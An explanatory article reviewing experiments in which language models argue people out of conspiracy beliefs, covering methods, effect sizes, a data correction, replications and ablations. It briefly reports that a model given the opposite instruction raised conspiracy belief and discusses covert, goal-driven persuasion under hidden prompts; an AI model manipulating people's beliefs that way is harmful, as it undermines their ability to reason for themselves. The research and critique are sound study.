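# AI dialogues that reduce conspiracy beliefs, and what they show about legitimate persuasion

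## What are these dialogues, and why do they raise a question about persuasion?

A debunking dialogue is a short written conversation in which a language model argues against a conspiracy theory that the other person believes. A language model is a computer program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. The method became widely known through *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, published in *Science* in September 2024. Participants' belief in the theories they discussed fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Researchers have since tried similar conversations on other subjects. Rand lists climate change, childhood vaccination and charitable giving among them in *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI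 Dialogues*.

These psychology experiments bear on an older ethical question about when and how one party may try to change another's mind.

### One conversation

Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints an exchange with a participant who believed that aliens had appeared at a shopping mall in Miami. The participant said that every police officer in the city seemed to have turned up, which made little sense if the cause was an unarmed fight among teenagers, as the news reported, and that a video showed what looked like an alien. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into a one-sentence claim that aliens had been at the mall and the media had passed the event off as a juvenile fight. The participant rated that claim 78 on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true").

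The argument then ran for three rounds. The model began by granting that it was fair to wonder about such a large police response, then addressed the participant's reasons. It said that police send many officers to crowded places because they cannot know in advance how serious a report will be, that video is easy to alter, and that a costume or a shadow can look strange on it. It added that a real alien visit would have drawn attention around the world. The participant then brought up a photograph of a figure surrounded by police, although nobody had been arrested, and asked why the place was so brightly lit. The model replied that police light a scene to see and to deter, and that they may hold someone briefly and then let the person go. It also appealed to Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation is often the most likely. The participant conceded that perhaps it had been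 "truly just an overblown altercation." The model's third message mostly encouraged the participant to stay curious. The participant's last message read, in part, "Pretty amazed you were able to change my mind," and their second rating was 12.

A fall of 66 points is far above the average, yet the argument that produced it was largely speculative. GPT-4 Turbo had no web access, and nearly everything it said about the incident was a possibility (the figure *might* have been a detainee, the video *could* have been a prank) rather than a known fact about that day in Miami. Other conversations used harder evidence. The Los Angeles Times, in *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their conspiracy theory beliefs* (2024), describes one participant who doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers because it does not melt steel. The model answered that the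 fuel burns at up to 1,832 degrees, hot enough to weaken steel. Another participant thought that Princess Diana had died so that Prince Charles could remarry, and learned that he had waited eight years to do so.

### How the experiments worked

Costello and colleagues included these conversations in online surveys that took roughly 25 to 30 minutes and ran between January and March 2024. The participants were Americans from a commercial panel whose members are paid to answer surveys. In the first study, they rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, and later described one they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. For the second study, the researchers dropped the list in case it had influenced people's answers. They also softened the label, asking about theories that attribute major events to secret plans and saying only that "some people" call these conspiracy theories.

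In everyday speech, "conspiracy theory" often implies that the theory is false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a claim that two or more actors secretly worked together toward some outcome, in a matter that concerns the public but is not publicly known. Some of these claims are true. The CIA ran MK-Ultra, a program of experiments on unwitting people, and tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking. But most of the theories that participants bring to these studies are false. An automated fact-check in the 2026 experiments classed 91% of them as false and 2% as true.

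The theory that a participant names is the *focal belief*. The model was instructed to restate it in one sentence, without judgment and in terms a believer would accept. The participant then rated the sentence, which let the researchers measure very different beliefs in the same way. They excluded people who named no real conspiracy theory, rated their own theory below the midpoint of 50, or found the summary inaccurate. After a correction to the data in September 2026, the main analyses include 2,044 believers with complete ratings, according to the paper's accompanying archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024).

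About 60% of the believers, chosen at random, went on to a debunking dialogue. The researchers gave the model a *system prompt*, the instructions that a model receives before a conversation and that the user does not see. It included the theory, the person's rating, and the goal, which was to "very effectively persuade" users to stop believing the theory. The person's written reasons followed as the opening message of the conversation. In the prompt, the researchers asked for simple language, persuasion based on the users' "own reasoning," and a conversation that would let people "reflect on, and change, their beliefs." They did not tell the model to be accurate, so any truthfulness it showed came from its earlier training at OpenAI.

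The conversation took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants spent much of that time reading, since the model's messages often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, and arrived all at once after a pause. They then rated the same sentence again. Participants in the first study were also invited to repeat the ratings after ten days and two months.

The other 40% formed the *control condition*, a comparison group that shows what would have happened without the argument. People may change a rating because someone has asked them twice, or because half an hour of typing has tired them. This group therefore also had three rounds of conversation with the model, but about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. The pets conversation was useful because the researchers had told the model to treat it as an exercise in disagreement,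 so some people in the control condition also argued with a machine, but not about a conspiracy. The three versions gave similar results, and the researchers pooled them.

Psychologists express how far apart the two groups ended up as an *effect size*, usually written *d*. It is the difference between the groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 15 points and the people who had the debunking dialogue finish an average of 12 points below the control group, *d* is 12/15, or 0.8. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

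### Why psychologists were surprised

Many in the field would have predicted almost no effect. On the prevailing account, people adopt conspiracy theories to regain a sense of control, to feel certain and secure, or to feel special for knowing what others do not. Shared theories can also tie a person to a group. Whitson and Galinsky (2008), one of the papers usually cited for this view, linked a lack of control to seeing patterns that are not there. Costello told the Los Angeles Times that a secret society in charge of everything is, in a way, a more comfortable thought than a world where "entropy and chaos rule."

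If a belief serves this kind of purpose, a believer who gives it up loses something that facts cannot replace, and so has a motive to find fault with the facts. Psychologists call it *motivated reasoning* when people judge evidence by whether they welcome the conclusion. In much of the classic research on political attitudes, researchers were just as skeptical that facts could change minds, and for the same reason, as *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) recounts.

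Earlier attempts supported the pessimists' view. Costello and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 273 results from past interventions, with an average effect of 0.16 on a measure nearly identical to *d*. But in much of that work, researchers tried to make people more resistant to conspiracy theories in general, or presented arguments to people they had not selected for believing the theory. They were not trying to argue committed believers out of their views.

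Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had failed because of the arguments used. Two people who both think the 2020 election was stolen may have different reasons, and a general rebuttal will miss most of them. Committed believers also tend to know a lot about their subject, much of it wrong, and can outtalk a skeptic who has only a general sense that the theory is absurd. A language model can draw on a large amount of information and answer the specific reason a person gives. In MIT Sloan's announcement, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), Costello said "Our explanation is more mundane" and explained that much of the time, people had lacked the right information. Even so, he told Neuroscience News that he was "quite surprised at first" by the result. Pennycook said in The New York Times' *This Chatbot Pulls People Away From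 Conspiracy Theories* that the work "does overturn a lot of how we thought about conspiracies."

The experiments are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the needs account, in which conspiracy beliefs are all but immune to facts. They are compatible with a weaker version, since a person might adopt a theory for comfort and still drop it when the evidence turns against it. The researchers asked some participants how important the theory was to their view of the world, but did not measure which needs it met. They accept that needs and motives may play a part. Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, went further and told the Los Angeles Times that most participants had kept their beliefs after hearing good rebuttals from a courteous partner. He saw in this "more resistance than there is open-mindedness." The results fit both readings, since belief fell by a fifth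 on average and most of it remained.

### The puzzle

If the evidence caused most of the change in belief, as Costello and colleagues think, the dialogues look like *rational persuasion*, which means changing a person's mind by offering reasons and evidence that they can assess. The participant in the Miami case could weigh each point and objected to several. The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker, who assessed 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. They also point to how long the change lasted. An established theory in psychology distinguishes a "central" route to persuasion, where people think an argument through, from a "peripheral" one, where they respond to surface cues such as a speaker's confidence or charm. According to the theory, beliefs formed by the central route last longer. A change that lasts two months fits the central route, but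 this evidence is indirect, because it infers how people thought from how long they stayed convinced.

*Manipulation*, by contrast, is influence that is neither force nor rational persuasion, and that most people think is wrong. Philosophers disagree about its exact definition, but ordinary examples include a salesman inventing a deadline or a relative working on someone's guilt. The debunking dialogues are hard to classify because, apart from their accuracy, they resemble what a skilled manipulator does. Such a person finds out what the target believes and how firmly, and starts from there. The model had the participant's reasons and a numerical rating of their confidence. It also gave compliments, and in one conversation praised a participant for "critically examining historical events" before explaining why the examination had gone wrong. And it was effective within minutes, with people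 whom others had given up on.

Most importantly, the researchers had settled the conclusion before the participant typed a word, and the prompt did not tell the model what to do if it found the participant's case convincing. Rand responds that participants who named a real conspiracy, such as MK-Ultra, did not on average come to doubt it. "It wasn't like mind control," he told the Los Angeles Times; the model was "essentially following facts." But the evidence for this is weak. Only 1.2% of participants in the second study named a theory of this kind, and in the original analysis the estimate for them was compatible with anything from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. That is too few cases to show what the model does when its instructions conflict with the facts. The 2026 experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues give more reason for concern, because a model with the opposite instruction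 also raised belief in conspiracy theories.

A further worry is that the dialogues could be paternalistic even if everything the chatbot says is true. *Paternalism* is interfering with people for their own good without their consent. *Epistemic paternalism* is interfering with how people form beliefs, without their consent, to make those beliefs more accurate. Courts do this when they keep a defendant's past convictions from a jury for fear that the jurors will give them too much weight. A debunking dialogue doesn't withhold information in this way, and people in a study have at least agreed to take part. But Rand has also suggested buying search advertisements that would invite people who look up the "deep state" to talk to the chatbot, and those people would not have agreed to be in a study.

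None of these features is objectionable on its own. A teacher whose pupil thinks the Earth is flat also knows what conclusion the pupil should reach, starts from the pupil's own reasons and hopes to succeed, and we don't call that manipulation. But the pupil knows it is a lesson, and the teacher believes the conclusion and could in principle be argued out of it. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions gave it a goal, and the person reading its replies could not see those instructions.

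## How much did the dialogues change belief, and do the findings stand?

In the first of their two main studies, Costello and colleagues found that belief in the focal theory fell 16.8 points more after a debunking dialogue than after a conversation about something else (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). Allowing for chance, the true average differences plausibly lie between 14 and 20 points for Study 1 and between 10 and 15 for Study 2. These are the figures first published in 2024, before the researchers corrected their data.

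### What the averages mean

Participants who had the debunking dialogue lost 21.4% of their initial belief in Study 1 and 19.4% in Study 2, while the control groups lost 1.0% and 2.9%. On the survey's scale, 75 meant "probably true" and 50 meant "uncertain." Someone who began at 80 and changed by the average amount would finish at about 63 in the first study and 64 in the second, roughly halfway between "probably true" and "uncertain."

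Most participants still believed their theory afterward. In Study 1, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below 50, the midpoint labeled "uncertain," against 2.4% of the control group. Nearly three quarters stayed at 50 or above, though some of them may have been at exactly 50. The size of the change also varied widely. The participant in the Miami case fell 66 points, while others moved far less than the average of 17.

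The d values need some care because they depend on how much participants' ratings varied. Costello and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of ratings before the conversation, having already excluded everyone who started below 50. This exclusion narrowed the spread of ratings, which made d larger. A difference of 16.8 points with a d of 1.15 implies a standard deviation of less than 15 points. In a later experiment on antisemitic theories, where ratings varied more, a 13.1-point difference gave a d of only 0.64, whereas Study 2 had a d of 0.79 with a smaller fall in belief.

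*The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 56 samples from earlier experiments, with almost 28,000 people, and found an average effect of 0.16. Where those experiments did not select believers, many participants had little belief to lose. The dialogues almost certainly reduced belief more than the earlier interventions did, but probably not by the factor of five or seven that a direct comparison suggests.

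### Who changed, and for how long

When participants in Study 1 repeated their ratings after ten days and two months, average belief in the focal theory had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated changes were 0.6 and 0.03 points, neither distinguishable from zero.

By two months, 32% of the people who had argued with the model and 31% of the control group had dropped out. Those who returned had started with about the same level of belief as those who didn't, but people whose belief had risen again might still have been less willing to return. To allow for this, Costello and colleagues assumed that everyone missing from the follow-up had gone back to their starting belief, and they still found a difference of 12.7 points. However, they put the missing at 14% of participants, which is closer to the dropout at ten days than at two months. If the 32% missing at two months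 had all gone back to their starting belief, about 11 of the original 16.8 points would still remain.

The dialogues probably do work on people who are most committed to their theory, but less well, and the size of the effect is uncertain. Among participants who rated the theory's importance to them 8 out of 8, the estimated effect was only 5.8 points, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 11.4. The researchers stress that even this effect was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a difference so large, but it only just passed that test. They also used a machine-learning method to estimate effects for people with different combinations of traits, which gave a typical fall of about 10 points for those who called their theory extremely important.

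Other signs of entrenchment mattered less than one might expect. The effect was about 9 points among people who endorsed nearly all of the 15 well-known theories on the researchers' list, 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election, and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. People who trusted institutions or AI more tended to change their minds more.

Study 1 participants also became less convinced of theories that the model had never discussed. Belief in the other listed theories that each person had believed beforehand fell by an average of 9.4 points after a debunking dialogue and by 3.3 points in the control condition, and most of the difference remained two months later. Costello and colleagues take this as evidence of a change in general outlook, which would be striking because an argument about the moon landing, for example, contains no facts about the death of Princess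 Diana.

It is harder to say whether people also behaved differently. In Study 2, participants who had the dialogue said they would be more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. They were not clearly less willing to join a protest in support of it, but few had been willing to begin with. The researchers had also planned a test of actual behavior, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote a petition against each person's theory and the person decided whether to sign. It failed because many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. For someone who thought the government was hiding aliens, the model proposed a petition for more government openness about aliens. The researchers had other people rate the petitions, and dropped the measure after finding that most raters agreed a petition was against the theory in only about half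 of cases.

### How accurate was the model?

These results would mean much less if the model had persuaded people with invented evidence. The professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims from example conversations on each of the 11 main topics, and found almost all of them true and none of them biased toward liberals or conservatives. Costello and colleagues also cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo invented 2.5% of its claims when summarizing documents, but summarizing a document is easier than recalling the details of the Kennedy assassination.

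Finding no false claims among the 128 checked is good evidence that the model was mostly accurate, but the check was small relative to more than a thousand debunking dialogues, each with three long replies. Even if the 128 claims had been a random sample, this result would be compatible with a false-claim rate of up to about 2%. Claims from the same conversation also tend to be right or wrong together, so 128 claims from a few conversations are weaker evidence than 128 from separate ones.

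### The correction

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*. In June the journal issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice warning readers of possible problems in a paper while the editors investigate. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers had learned of problems that made some of the paper's exact numbers hard to reproduce from the public data.

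They investigated and found two faults. The code behind the results screened participants slightly differently from how the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors' version of the paper has at least one visible mismatch, since its abstract reports 2,190 believers while its methods section lists samples of 774 and 1,553, which total 2,327.

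The researchers sent *Science* their raw data, a corrected analysis and new results. They reported that the new results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and "substantive size." Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Costello said none of the findings or conclusions would change, but declined to give details while the journal was reviewing the new analysis.

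On September 29, 2026, Costello and colleagues posted corrected data in the paper's public archive. After proper screening, Study 1 has 748 participants and Study 2 has 1,346. The primary analyses include the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who gave complete ratings. The paper had reported "robust" standard errors, a measure of uncertainty that allows for ratings being more scattered in one group than in another, but the original code used a simpler method for the main results. The correction keeps the simpler method and changes the description. The choice of method affects the margins of uncertainty more than the estimates.

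The new archive still describes a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The revised tables are in a separate package on Zenodo, a public research repository. *Science* does not appear to have published a correction as of early December 2026. The 2024 estimates above are all the original ones.

The correction seems likely to adjust the estimates rather than overturn them. The corrected Study 2 sample is about 13% smaller than the original. For the effect among the remaining people to be only half the published 12.3 points, the people removed would need to have shown an average effect of more than 50 points, which is very hard to believe. This calculation assumes that the correction mostly removed records and left the rest unchanged, so it doesn't replace the journal's review. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that journals could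 prevent many such problems by rerunning a paper's analyses from the authors' data and code before accepting it.

### Do the results replicate?

New experiments are a better test than corrected files, because an error in the 2024 data cannot affect them. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. They preregistered their plan and predictions, then ran the experiment in January 2025. Some participants argued with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Others talked to it about working from home. A third group also talked to it about working from home, then saw a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous.

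Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, ran two experiments before the 2024 presidential election with 1,802 Republicans who thought there was fraud in the 2020 election. They compared the usual dialogue with one in which the model said the theory was wrong but was instructed not to use evidence or reasoning. The second experiment added a control group that debated cats versus dogs.

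A method that depends on evidence is hardest to use on an event that has only just happened. For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views in the days after a gunman shot and injured Donald Trump in July 2024, and another 1,042 about a week after the activist Charlie Kirk was murdered in September 2025. The dialogues used two versions of Google's Gemini. Some participants instead read a list of 15 checked facts from news organizations.

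The table gives the additional fall in belief, in points out of 100, that the debunking dialogue produced in each comparison.

| Experiment | Compared with an unrelated chat | Compared with another message |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, Study 1 (original figures) | 16.8 | |
| Costello and colleagues, Study 2 (original figures) | 12.3 | |
| Rabb and colleagues, antisemitic theories | 13.1 | 9.3 (warning) |
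| Hopkins and colleagues, 2020 election, first experiment | | 4.1 (contradiction without evidence) |
| Hopkins and colleagues, 2020 election, second experiment | 4.4 | 4.6 (contradiction without evidence) |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Trump shooting | 7.0 | 5.6 (list of facts) |
| Costello, Rabb and colleagues, Kirk assassination | 7.5 | 6.5 (list of facts) |

Belief fell in every experiment, with models from three companies, but by very different amounts. The result for antisemitic theories is the most impressive, because these theories are centuries old and tied to prejudice, yet the effect was about as large as in 2024. The effect was somewhat weaker among people who believed most of these theories. The dialogues did not improve participants' opinion of Jews overall, but among the 266 who started with an unfavorable opinion, it rose by 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the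 control group.

The effect on these antisemitic beliefs faded more than in the original study. Rabb and colleagues contacted participants again after about five weeks, and 896 responded. The researchers checked how well each person's immediate change in belief predicted their change five weeks later. The result would be 1 if nothing had faded and 0 if everything had, and it was 0.49. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67 after the conversation and had risen only to 70 at the follow-up, so about 80% of the fall remained. Both figures can be right, because belief in the control group also drifted down over those weeks. Some of what looks like a lasting effect would therefore have happened anyway, so it is safer to say that about half of the effect lasted.

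The election results are the weakest. A fall of 4 points would take someone from 85 to 81, and in the samples that Hopkins and colleagues had specified in advance, belief fell by only 2.4 and 3.1 points. In their first experiment, the dialogue also didn't make people more confident that votes would be counted fairly in 2024. In the original studies, by contrast, belief in theories about the 2020 election fell by 10.6 points, possibly because participants chose the topic themselves, while Hopkins and colleagues recruited Republicans for their views on the election, in the months before the next one. Conway (2025), in *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found a median change of zero, but only 15 people in that study discussed the election, too few to be conclusive.

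The effect of 7 points after the Trump shooting is surprising, because hardly anything was known about the gunman or his motives. But the participants' suspicions were only days old, which may have made them easier to change. The model can also get recent events wrong. In 34 conversations about the Kirk assassination, it told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Seven of these conversations were with people in the main analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results. Still, a chatbot that denies a widely reported killing is unlikely to persuade people to trust official accounts. The fact-check of 128 claims covered older theories, so it doesn't show how often the model makes this kind of error.

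Costello, Rabb and colleagues later asked participants about other events, rather than the same belief again, and the results were mixed. Two months after the first shooting, police caught a second man who had apparently planned to kill Trump. Participants who had argued with the model about the first attempt had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan, and the earlier dialogue had made no difference. The dialogue did seem to lower belief in popular conspiracy theories in general by 3.3 points, but this result was barely significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for which participants had come back.

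Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored all of these studies except Conway's. They also co-authored *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 955 people, which found that the method still worked when participants believed the model was a human expert. A research group that replicates its own work can repeat its own mistakes, so independent replications are especially valuable. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the 2024 results in two experiments at Dartmouth. This independent support is encouraging, but Retraction Watch gives no sample sizes or estimates for either experiment.

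### Doubts about the method

Everyone in these experiments qualified by expressing a conspiratorial belief, usually with a high rating. Some will have rated their theory higher than they normally would, and will tend to rate it lower the next time even without a dialogue, an effect called *regression to the mean*. This can't explain most of the drop after the dialogues, because the control group qualified in the same way and its members' belief hardly fell. Regression matters more over longer periods, as the follow-up on antisemitic theories showed.

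Describing a theory and the evidence for it might also temporarily change how strongly people believe it, which would distort the first rating. In Study 1, 303 participants wrote about a theory they had already rated on an earlier list. Costello and colleagues compared those earlier ratings with the ones after the conversation and found an effect of 12 points, so such a distortion can't explain much of the result.

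It is harder to rule out a *demand effect*, in which participants tell researchers what they want to hear. Someone who has spent eight minutes with a polite program plainly designed to change their mind may lower their rating out of courtesy. Rabb and colleagues included the warning message partly to test for this. The message made the purpose of the study obvious without offering any evidence, and it lowered belief by only about 4 points, compared with 13 for the dialogue. They also cite research that found very little sign of demand effects in online survey experiments, where nobody is watching. Costello, Rabb and colleagues add that people are unlikely to remember, one or two months later, what a researcher wanted.

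These are good replies, but a short warning puts less social pressure on people than a conversation does. The second election experiment is a closer test, because the model argued with people without giving evidence. Participants' confidence in their own claims did not fall, which counts strongly against courtesy as the explanation. However, Hopkins and colleagues also asked how likely it was that fraud had changed the outcome of the 2020 election. In the sample they had specified in advance, the dialogue without evidence lowered these ratings by 3.3 points and the one with evidence by 2.8. In their main analysis, the effect of the dialogue without evidence was smaller and not statistically significant. So some people may have been reacting to the contradiction itself, at least on the broader question, which could explain a change of a few points but not one of 13 or 17.

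Uneven dropout can also exaggerate an effect if people who dislike the argument leave and the more persuadable ones stay. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with three in the unrelated chat and none among those who read the list of facts. The researchers counted everyone who quit as having kept the same level of belief. They also tried a much harsher correction, which assumes the dropouts differed from the others in whatever way would most weaken the result. The advantage over the unrelated chat mostly held under that correction, but the Trump experiment was too small to show that the advantage over the list of facts did.

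Another limitation is that the participants were all Americans who take surveys for pay. Costello and colleagues matched their samples to the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity, but they excluded people who failed a short writing test and, in Study 2, people using a phone. The remaining participants were probably more willing than most people to read several screens of text. The team repeated the experiment on Lucid, a panel whose members are less attentive and mostly take commercial surveys, and found an effect of 11 points. This suggests the method doesn't depend on unusually diligent readers. But the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested it outside the United States, or on people who are active in conspiracy groups or attend their events.

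Outside a study, believers can close the chat window. Costello and colleagues think it "quite unlikely" that many entrenched believers will choose to talk to such a chatbot. If 2% of believers accepted an invitation and responded like the participants in Study 1, average belief among everyone invited would fall by about a third of a point. The people who accept may not be typical, since those who trust AI are presumably the most likely to start a dialogue, and the dialogues worked better on them. Rabb and colleagues suggest reaching believers through advertisements, recommendations from people they trust, and chatbots built into search engines and social media. They also warn that some people could see the chatbot as part of the conspiracy and come away more convinced.

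## What in the dialogue changes people's minds?

Distrust of the chatbot would be a serious obstacle if the dialogues work because people trust a machine, but less so if they work because of the arguments. The 2024 experiments could not show which explanation is right, because the dialogues combined counterevidence, courteous attention, long passages of fluent prose, and a partner that the researchers had introduced as neutral.

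### The rival explanations

One explanation is that the evidence itself changes people's minds, as Costello and colleagues suspected from the start. Someone who gives reasons for a belief and then reads good answers to them should become less sure of it. If this is right, a dialogue without evidence should change beliefs very little, and changes to tone, length or framing should hardly matter.

Another possible explanation is that people defer to a machine, or feel less need to defend themselves against one. Annie Duke, a cognitive psychologist and poker champion, suspected in a newspaper column quoted by Nautilus that talking to something other than a human "didn't trigger identity in the same way." If so, the effect should shrink when people learn that the AI has an agenda or think they are talking to a person, and it should nearly vanish among people who distrust AI.

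Having the conversation might also matter more than what the AI says in it. In *deep canvassing*, campaigners have long, nonjudgmental talks with voters, and the resulting changes in attitude last unusually long. Patient attention from an AI may have the same effect. Alternatively, the AI may wear people down by answering every objection with several more paragraphs. If either explanation is right, the effect should be weaker when the conversation is framed as a debate, the replies are shorter, or the AI sends only one message.

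Finally, the drop might come partly from how the researchers measured belief. Participants describe their evidence before the first rating, and doing so may change that rating. If the sentence they rate says that NASA faked the moon landing because the flag waves, a lower second rating may mean only that the person no longer thinks the flag is evidence of a hoax. If these effects contribute to the drop, it should shrink when participants rate their belief before describing their evidence, or when the sentence leaves that evidence out.

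### Taking the dialogue apart

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations by *ablation*, which means removing or altering one feature of a treatment to see whether the effect depends on it. In Study 1, they randomly assigned 1,290 American believers to the standard dialogue with GPT-4 or to one of seven altered versions. Participants' average starting belief was 82.

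In three versions, the researchers changed the model's instructions. In the inform-only version, they dropped the goal of persuasion and asked for accurate information about the evidence, including why the main claims were true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. In another, they asked for the shortest possible replies, which roughly halved the length. In the version without evidence, they kept the goal of persuasion but ruled out "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and anything else based on reasons. The model still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

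Two versions changed only what participants were told beforehand, either that the AI would try to persuade them or that they were about to debate it. The last two changed the measurement. Study 2 had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2. The researchers compared the standard dialogue with a single tailored message and with a chat about an unrelated topic.

The table shows how far belief fell, in points out of 100, and how each version compares with the standard dialogue in the same study, after adjusting for starting belief. A positive difference means that belief fell further than with the standard dialogue. The true difference has about a 95% chance of being within the range in brackets.

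| Version | Fall in belief | Difference from the standard dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 | |
| Model told only to inform | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| Short replies | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| Debate framing | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| Announced aim to persuade | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
| Participant's evidence left out of the rated sentence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
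| First rating before describing evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| Persuasion without evidence | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| **Study 2** | | |
| Standard dialogue | 14.6 | |
| Single tailored message | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| Unrelated chat | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

In Study 1, the version without evidence was the only altered dialogue that clearly weakened the effect. Belief fell by 3.8 points in that version. The control group in Study 2 fell by 1.4 points without any argument, so persuasion may account for only 2 or 3 of the 3.8 points. Earlier election experiments by Hopkins and colleagues showed a similar contrast for a single theory.

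In the conversations without evidence, the model still acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and told stories. In 91% of its opening messages, it encouraged participants to think about other people, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. When the researchers used GPT-4o to rate the transcripts, these messages scored as high on rapport-building as the standard ones, yet the conversations did little to reduce belief. The inform-only version scored far lower on rapport-building, but the researchers detected no loss in its effect on belief.

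The inform-only result also bears on the worry that the conclusion was settled in advance. These instructions didn't tell the model to change the participant's mind, and it could report that a theory was well supported. The instruction to persuade seems to have added little. But the new instructions were not perfectly neutral, since they called the belief a "conspiracy theory," which hints that it is false.

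Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them that their belief was not true also made little difference, but the warning was softened a sentence later, when they read that they should remember the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental." People in the debate version read the same reassurance. The AI's own instructions were also unchanged in that version, so the result shows the effect of expecting an opponent rather than facing one.

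How beliefs were measured explains little of the effect, since neither change to the procedure made a detectable difference. The back-and-forth doesn't explain most of it either, because the single message produced an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. Conversation probably adds something, but one message leaves no time to build a relationship or wear anyone down.

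All the versions were tailored, including the single message, which answered the reasons the participant had given. By contrast, in the experiments on the Trump shooting and the Kirk assassination, the fixed list of facts seems to have lowered belief by only a point or so more than an unrelated chat did. The comparison is loose because little was known about those events, but it suggests that tailoring the evidence to the person may matter more than conversing with them.

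### How much the comparisons can rule out

Each altered version in Study 1 had between 127 and 164 participants. With groups of that size, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 to 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. They could easily have missed a loss of 3 points.

For this reason they also estimated, after seeing the data, how likely each version was to have kept at least half of the effect. The probability was 97% or more for all six versions that contained evidence. The version with the announced aim is the least certain, with only a 68% chance of having kept at least three quarters of the effect. On average, though, the six versions lowered belief by 0.6 points more than the standard dialogue, so it is unlikely that several of them were much less effective.

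Removing one feature at a time has another weakness, because the remaining features can make up for the missing one. A person who would overlook either a cold tone or a declared agenda on its own might not overlook both together. Costello and colleagues did not test removing several features at once.

The version without evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of evidence. A model that is not allowed to reason cannot properly answer what someone has said, and one participant complained that it "kind of just reverted back to its message of not questioning the unknown." Some of the lost effect may therefore be due to the model's evasiveness. The researchers accept that their instructions removed several things at once, including specific facts, sources and precision.

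### Facts or reasons?

The title *Just the Facts* slightly overstates what the experiments show, because the researchers banned logic and alternative explanations along with facts. The argument in the Miami case, for instance, consisted almost entirely of alternative explanation.

The researchers tried to identify which persuasion strategies mattered by having GPT-4o rate the model's opening messages for 16 of them. The strategies came from a list that GPT-4 Turbo had originally suggested, and the researchers grouped them into five families. Belief fell further when the message relied more on factual and logical rebuttal, by about 4.9 points for each standard deviation, and when it relied more on citing sources and experts, by 3.2 points. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relation to the change in belief.

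Against conspiracy theories, answering a person's own reasons well seems to matter more than giving many facts. A standard conversation in Study 1 contained about 26 factual claims, roughly half of them concrete and checkable, and the number of concrete claims had no relation to how far belief fell. The short replies contained a third fewer claims and lowered belief no less. Belief fell further when a larger share of the claims were inferences, for example that a faked moon landing would require thousands of people to keep a secret for over 50 years. It fell less when a larger share were moral or political. In experiments on British political issues, by contrast, telling a model to use many facts was the most persuasive strategy.

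People who had already heard many arguments against their theory responded about as strongly as everyone else. This suggests that the model did more than repeat familiar rebuttals, although the survey did not record which arguments people had heard.

These analyses are suggestive at best. The researchers designed them after the experiments, language models did the coding, and nobody randomized how much evidence each participant received within a version. A model may also write a better rebuttal when the theory is easier to refute, in which case the theory's weakness would explain both the rebuttal and the drop in belief.

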